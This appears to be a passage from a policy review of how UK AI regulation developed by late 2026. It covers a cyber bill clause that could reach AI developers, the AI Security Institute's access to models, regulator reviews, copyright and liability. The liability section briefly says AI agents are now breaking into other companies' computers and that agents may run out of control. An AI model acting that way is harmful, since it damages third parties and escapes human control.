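Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

### The amendment to the cyber bill

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. The amendment would change a bill that updates 2018 regulations on the security of the computer systems behind essential services, such as health, energy and drinking water. Ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). A Lords committee examined it on 1 and 3 September.

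The bill was not designed as an AI law, and some peers were unsure whether it covered AI products. In August, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, tabled an amendment that would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services it regulates. Her explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, says she wanted to find out whether the existing definition included large language models and chatbots. Peers often table such amendments to make a minister explain a bill, without expecting to change it.

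According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government's own amendment was meant to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would set out the detail later in secondary legislation, after consulting industry. Ministers make secondary legislation under powers in an Act, and Parliament can usually accept or reject it but not amend it.

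Critics thought the clause was far wider than this description suggests. Smith (2026) wrote in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Companies that refused could face sanctions.

On this reading, the bill could reach AI developers through their customers. It lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", firms whose failure could disrupt an essential service. Smith argued that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both come within the bill's scope. This could apply even to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

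The powers could plausibly reach that far, but a regulator would still have to decide that a particular supplier was critical. A company whose model helps run a power network is much more likely to be judged critical than one whose chatbot drafts the network's press releases. It is harder to predict how the powers would apply to a developer that publishes a model but has no contract with the energy company. Much would depend on the secondary legislation.

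Smith also feared that the clause would make foreign companies slower to release models in Britain, which has no comparable general-purpose models of its own and needs the best ones for cyber defence. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against the clause, because the British delays happened without any AI law. But they suggest that companies are willing to hold models back from a market of Britain's size, so the risk deserves some weight when ministers write the detailed rules.

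Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government tabled the clause a week before the Lords debate on Monday 26 October, which she expected to be the only real chance to examine it. The Commons had finished its detailed work on the bill four months earlier, and the Lords committees on the constitution and on the powers that bills give to ministers had reported on it in July. MPs would see the clause only if the Lords accepted it and sent the bill back, and debates at that stage are often short. Narayan had promised on 12 October to consider proposals with parliamentarians and experts, but the government tabled its text seven days later.

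Ministers had found a way to legislate on AI because a suitable bill happened to be available. Clark had complained in November 2023 that regulators got their powers in this way. A cyber security bill can deal with hacking and agents that run out of control, but it is the wrong place for rules on bias, liability or copyright.

The committee's bill, Labour's promised law and the 2026 clause are easy to confuse, because people have called all three "AI legislation":

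| | Who would be bound | What they would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's bill (August 2023) | Existing regulators | Take the white paper's five AI principles into account | Left out of the November 2023 King's Speech and never introduced |
| Labour's promised law (July 2024) | The few companies developing the most powerful models | Meet binding requirements, which reportedly included testing by AISI | Promised again in January 2025, then delayed; work reportedly lapsed by September 2026 |
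| The cyber bill clause (October 2026) | Organisations within the cyber regime, possibly including AI developers as critical suppliers | According to Smith, accept inspections and tests, and run their own tests if told to | Tabled on 19 October 2026; detailed rules to follow after consultation |

The clause is closer to Labour's promise than to the committee's bill, since it could apply directly to developers. But it would apply to them because of where their models are used, whereas Labour had intended to regulate the most powerful models regardless of where they were used. A developer could release a very capable model without being covered if no essential service depended on it. Developers also wouldn't know what they had to do until those further rules were made.

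On 30 November, after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which there was evidence that the attackers had used AI, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) said the prime minister wanted Britain "in the driving seat" during a very important year for AI regulation.

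At home, Burnham proposed a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising AI's benefits while reducing its risks. He did not commit to a new law. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws." In August 2023, the committee had made much the same complaint about the white paper's five principles.

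## What was done about the other recommendations and the twelve challenges

The law firm Wiggin counted nine recommendations in the interim report, including the bill. Several others concerned the Bletchley summit. The committee also recommended a review of the country's regulators and fuller details of the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, neither of which needed a new law. It suggested, less firmly, that the twelve challenges might require stronger coordination from the centre of government.

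### The review of regulators

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a "gap analysis" of regulators, covering their staff, their money and whether any needed new powers to enforce the white paper's principles. The government had already listed gap analysis among the white paper's central functions and promised to assess the main regulators' abilities within six months, but the committee added the question about powers.

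In February 2024 the government agreed to the analysis, announced £10 million to build up regulators' expertise, and asked some of them to publish their approach to AI by 30 April. The committee's final report asked ministers to publish the analysis too. Whittaker's *Governance of AI* summarises Labour's reply of January 2025, which offered regulators more support but apparently gave no date for publication.

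Probably no one finished the work. In February 2026 Chi Onwurah, Clark's successor as the committee's chair, asked Narayan about it at a hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps on AI were, and that ministers had instead considered one kind of harm at a time. He could not tell Onwurah whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own rules.

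Narayan did report one gap, though he thought it was largely theoretical. The Online Safety Act covers services that let users interact with each other or search the web, so a chatbot that does neither could fall outside it. Ministers had asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. Starmer had promised that month to make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026).

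Emran Mian cited this Act in 2023 as evidence that the law was keeping up, so the gap supports Clark's view that regulators' powers were worth checking.

In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators and asked each one for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", as a minister told the Lords in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). They did not ask which powers the regulators lacked. A regulator could mention a missing power in its plan, but it would have been better to ask directly. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* describes a wider shift from the Conservatives, who had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, to Labour, whose action plan encouraged regulators to promote it.

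### Central coordination

The government set up a central team, the Central AI Risk Function, to monitor existing and emerging risks. It announced the team in its November 2023 reply and added a steering committee of officials and regulators in 2024. The MPs' report had little influence on either, because the white paper had promised central functions five months earlier.

Ministers were still citing the risk function in January 2025. It is unclear what became of it after Burnham abolished DSIT, its home department, in July 2026.

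At the February 2026 hearing, Onwurah also asked who was responsible for the ethics of AI across government. Narayan replied that each department was responsible for its own, with shared standards from the Government Digital Service. He did not know what powers the Service had to enforce them.

Burnham's AI Taskforce is the strongest central body so far. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* reports that the Taskforce took over AISI and brought strategy, safety and industrial policy together. But it was not obviously designed to coordinate regulators, and it became less clear who was responsible for some issues. In October 2026 Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ministers to ask which of them was in charge of AI and copyright. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she said the answer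 "remains unclear".

### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The MPs welcomed the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million, and asked for details of its full membership, terms of reference and first pilot projects in public services. Within ten weeks of the request, the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which kept the safety research and left the public-service projects to other officials. By January 2025 another government team, the Incubator for AI, had worked on about 50 projects, according to Whittaker, though it had not published details of them all.

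Sunak had created the Taskforce before the committee reported, so the institute would almost certainly exist without the report. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and by October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several use its free testing software, Inspect.

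All of this depends on developers agreeing to share their models. In 2024 the committee asked the government to name any models the institute had been unable to test. Ministers replied that many of the details were commercially sensitive. When Onwurah asked in February 2026 about putting the institute on a statutory footing, Narayan said its access was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to change its design.

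He had a reason seven months later, when Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit one model earlier that month. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that the Trump administration withdrew its request after 17 days.

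A legal right to test models might not have prevented this. It would have given the companies a reason to refuse the US government, but they could instead have obeyed and delayed releasing their models in Britain. Without that right, they did not have to choose, because they could stop cooperating without breaking any British law.

The AI Security Institute does not seem to want such powers for itself. In October 2026 it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to work with the companies on good practice that might later inform formal standards. A report summarised by the news service MLex in July had found that the institute was good at identifying risks but had little connection to any regulator who could act on them.

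### Challenges on which the law changed

Parliament changed the law most clearly on misrepresentation and privacy, though it dealt with only part of each challenge. It made narrower changes on access to data and liability. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create, or ask someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. Sharing such images was already an offence. The committee's evidence on misrepresentation had dealt mostly with reputations and elections, so campaigners against online abuse probably influenced this law more than the committee did.

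In early 2026, the social media site X removed the chatbot Grok's function for making sexualised images after the government objected to the images. But in October Narayan told Parliament that people were using "nudification" tools to humiliate and blackmail others.

Other deepfakes remain less regulated. Britain does not require anyone to label AI-generated content, and existing law does not cover every unauthorised copy of a person's face or voice. Ministers planned to consult on these "digital replicas" in summer 2026, but on 13 October Dinenage was still asking when the consultation would start.

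On privacy, the same Act loosened the rules for decisions made entirely by computer. Organisations may now automate more of their important decisions, provided that they tell the people affected and let them challenge the result and ask for a human to review it. Narayan cited the new rules as the clearest case in which an organisation must meet conditions before it uses AI.

Police use of facial recognition, which took up much of the committee's discussion of privacy, still had no dedicated law when the Home Office opened a consultation on one in December 2025. By then, the National Physical Laboratory had tested the software used to search the Police National Database. At some threshold settings, the software wrongly matched black and Asian people more often than white people, much as the Metropolitan Police's live system had in the earlier tests, so it mattered more who set the threshold.

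### Challenges met with money or policy

Access to compute received the most money, though not steadily. The Conservatives committed over £1.5 billion to public supercomputers in 2023. Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived that one in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol planned under Sunak, opened in July 2025. Ministers also promised to increase the public computing power available to AI researchers twentyfold by 2030. That would help universities with the problem Sir Nigel Shadbolt described to the committee, but the largest companies' computing power is also growing quickly.

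There has been less progress on access to data. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) lists opening up public and private data among the aims of Labour's action plan. The 2025 Act lets ministers give researchers access to online platforms' information, but only to study online safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted a much broader right of access.

The main practical step on the Black Box challenge has been the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies had published only six records by November 2023. By January 2025 the government had made the standard mandatory for central departments, as a matter of policy, and was extending it to about 85 other public bodies. People can learn from a record that an office uses an algorithm and roughly how, but not why a complex model rejected a particular application, which was the committee's concern.

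Ministers did not set up a unit on AI and the future of work until January 2026, about two and a half years after the committee repeated Vallance's advice to identify the vulnerable sectors in advance. They also promised to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Training is useful whatever happens to jobs, but it does not help the government predict which jobs will disappear or decide what to do for people who cannot find another.

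The government has probably given the existential challenge more sustained attention than any other. Its measures are the AI Security Institute, a plan being prepared for incidents caused by AI agents, and the proposed clause in the cyber security bill, which is not yet law. The White House's request in September showed how easily the institute could be weakened.

### Challenges on which little was done

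The government has done least about bias, open source and liability. Bias was the first of the committee's twelve challenges. In 2026 Narayan told the human rights committee that organisations are accountable for discriminatory results under existing equality law, but this was already true in 2023. The government has also become less able to study bias. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, they ended its research on bias, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The institute had been the government's best-equipped body for that work.

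Ministers seem never to have taken a side on open source. Narayan's October 2026 statement on AI risk does not mention models that anyone can download. This omission is surprising, because the institute's testing before release gives a government much less control over a model once copies are on thousands of private computers.

On liability, Narayan said people harmed by AI could sue for breach of contract or negligence, or complain to bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office. Lord Murray of Blidworth asked whether those routes would be adequate if AI caused harm on a massive scale. Narayan acknowledged that this worried him, because offenders might automate faster than the authorities could.

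Parliament has settled liability in a few narrow cases. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes companies, rather than the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Ministers have also proposed making developers criminally liable for models that can produce images of child sexual abuse. Neither measure settles who pays when an AI agent, built by one company on another's model, breaks into a third company's computers. Agents are now doing this kind of damage, so liability is arguably the challenge that has grown most since 2023 and the one where the white paper's judgment of "too soon" has held up least well.

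### Copyright

The government has repeatedly changed its mind about copyright. In June 2023, the Intellectual Property Office began talks between developers and rights holders on a voluntary code, four months after the government withdrew its plan to let developers mine copyrighted work for any purpose. The talks had failed by February 2024. Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright* quotes the government as saying it was "now clear" that the group would not agree on an effective code.

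Labour tried again in December 2024 with a consultation on four options:

- leave the law alone;
- require a licence in every case;
- allow developers to mine any work they can lawfully obtain;
- allow mining unless the owner opts out, and require developers to be more open about what they use.

Ministers said they preferred the opt-out. Artists and publishers objected that it made them responsible for protecting work that already belonged to them, and doubted it would work. Some developers also disliked it, because other countries' rules were less restrictive.

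The dispute moved to Parliament, where the Lords tried to add protections for creators to the data bill that became the 2025 Act. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the compromise required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that an opt-out copyright exemption for AI is "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that only 3% of the 11,520 consultation responses supported it. That figure is a poor guide to public opinion, since many people sent template letters written by campaigns, but it does show how well the creative industries had organised.

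Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the government had no preferred option on AI and copyright. It would gather more evidence, encourage developers to disclose their sources and not intervene in the licensing market. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords communications committee, replied that "best practice alone" would not make developers buy licences. She called for a legal duty of transparency, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for the same duty. The government answered in August 2026 that it was still considering whether such a duty had a role.

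Doing nothing would keep the general requirement in British law to get permission before copying creators' work. But a developer can avoid that requirement by training its model in a country with looser rules and then selling it in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, and lost its main copyright argument in the High Court in 2025. It took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty loses again, the right to refuse permission will give creators little protection against models trained abroad.

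Publishers got more immediate help from the competition regulator. Southern (2026), in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features*, reported that in June 2026 the regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features and to credit sources more clearly. The regulator used powers from the digital markets law that Mian had mentioned to Clark in 2023. The order helps websites that depend on Google for readers, but it does not settle whether developers must pay for training data.

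### International coordination and the committee's warning

The committee feared that if Britain did not legislate, the EU or the United States would set the standard for everyone. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect that August. The committee's warning partly came true, because those duties apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it trained them.

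In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months. The EU was struggling to introduce the rules that the MPs had expected to become "hard to displace".

The American part of the forecast was less accurate. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and repeatedly rejected binding safety rules. His position appeared to be shifting by October 2026, when his AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The United States greatly influenced British policy in those years, but through the companies and pressure such as the September request, rather than through laws that other countries copied.

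On copyright, Britain did become a follower, as the committee had feared. The government said in its March 2026 report that it would watch how transparency rules work in the EU and parts of the United States before deciding on its own rules. The committee's bill would hardly have changed that, so this supports the committee's general worry more than it supports the bill.

Britain had more success in getting other countries to copy its institute than it could have expected with its regulation. It also stayed involved in the summits after Bletchley. It co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, but in Paris in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Narayan helped to launch an international report on AI safety, for which Britain had provided the secretariat. He told MPs afterwards that the discussion had moved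 from distant risks to harms people were already experiencing, such as threats to children. Clark had asked for much the same change in 2023, although the Indian hosts had their own reasons for making it.

Formal commitments have progressed more slowly. In September 2024, Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on the subject. Neither Britain nor any other signatory had ratified it by February 2026. Narayan saw no great obstacle to ratifying it, but said this required extensive work. He could not yet say whether Britain would apply the treaty to private companies in general.
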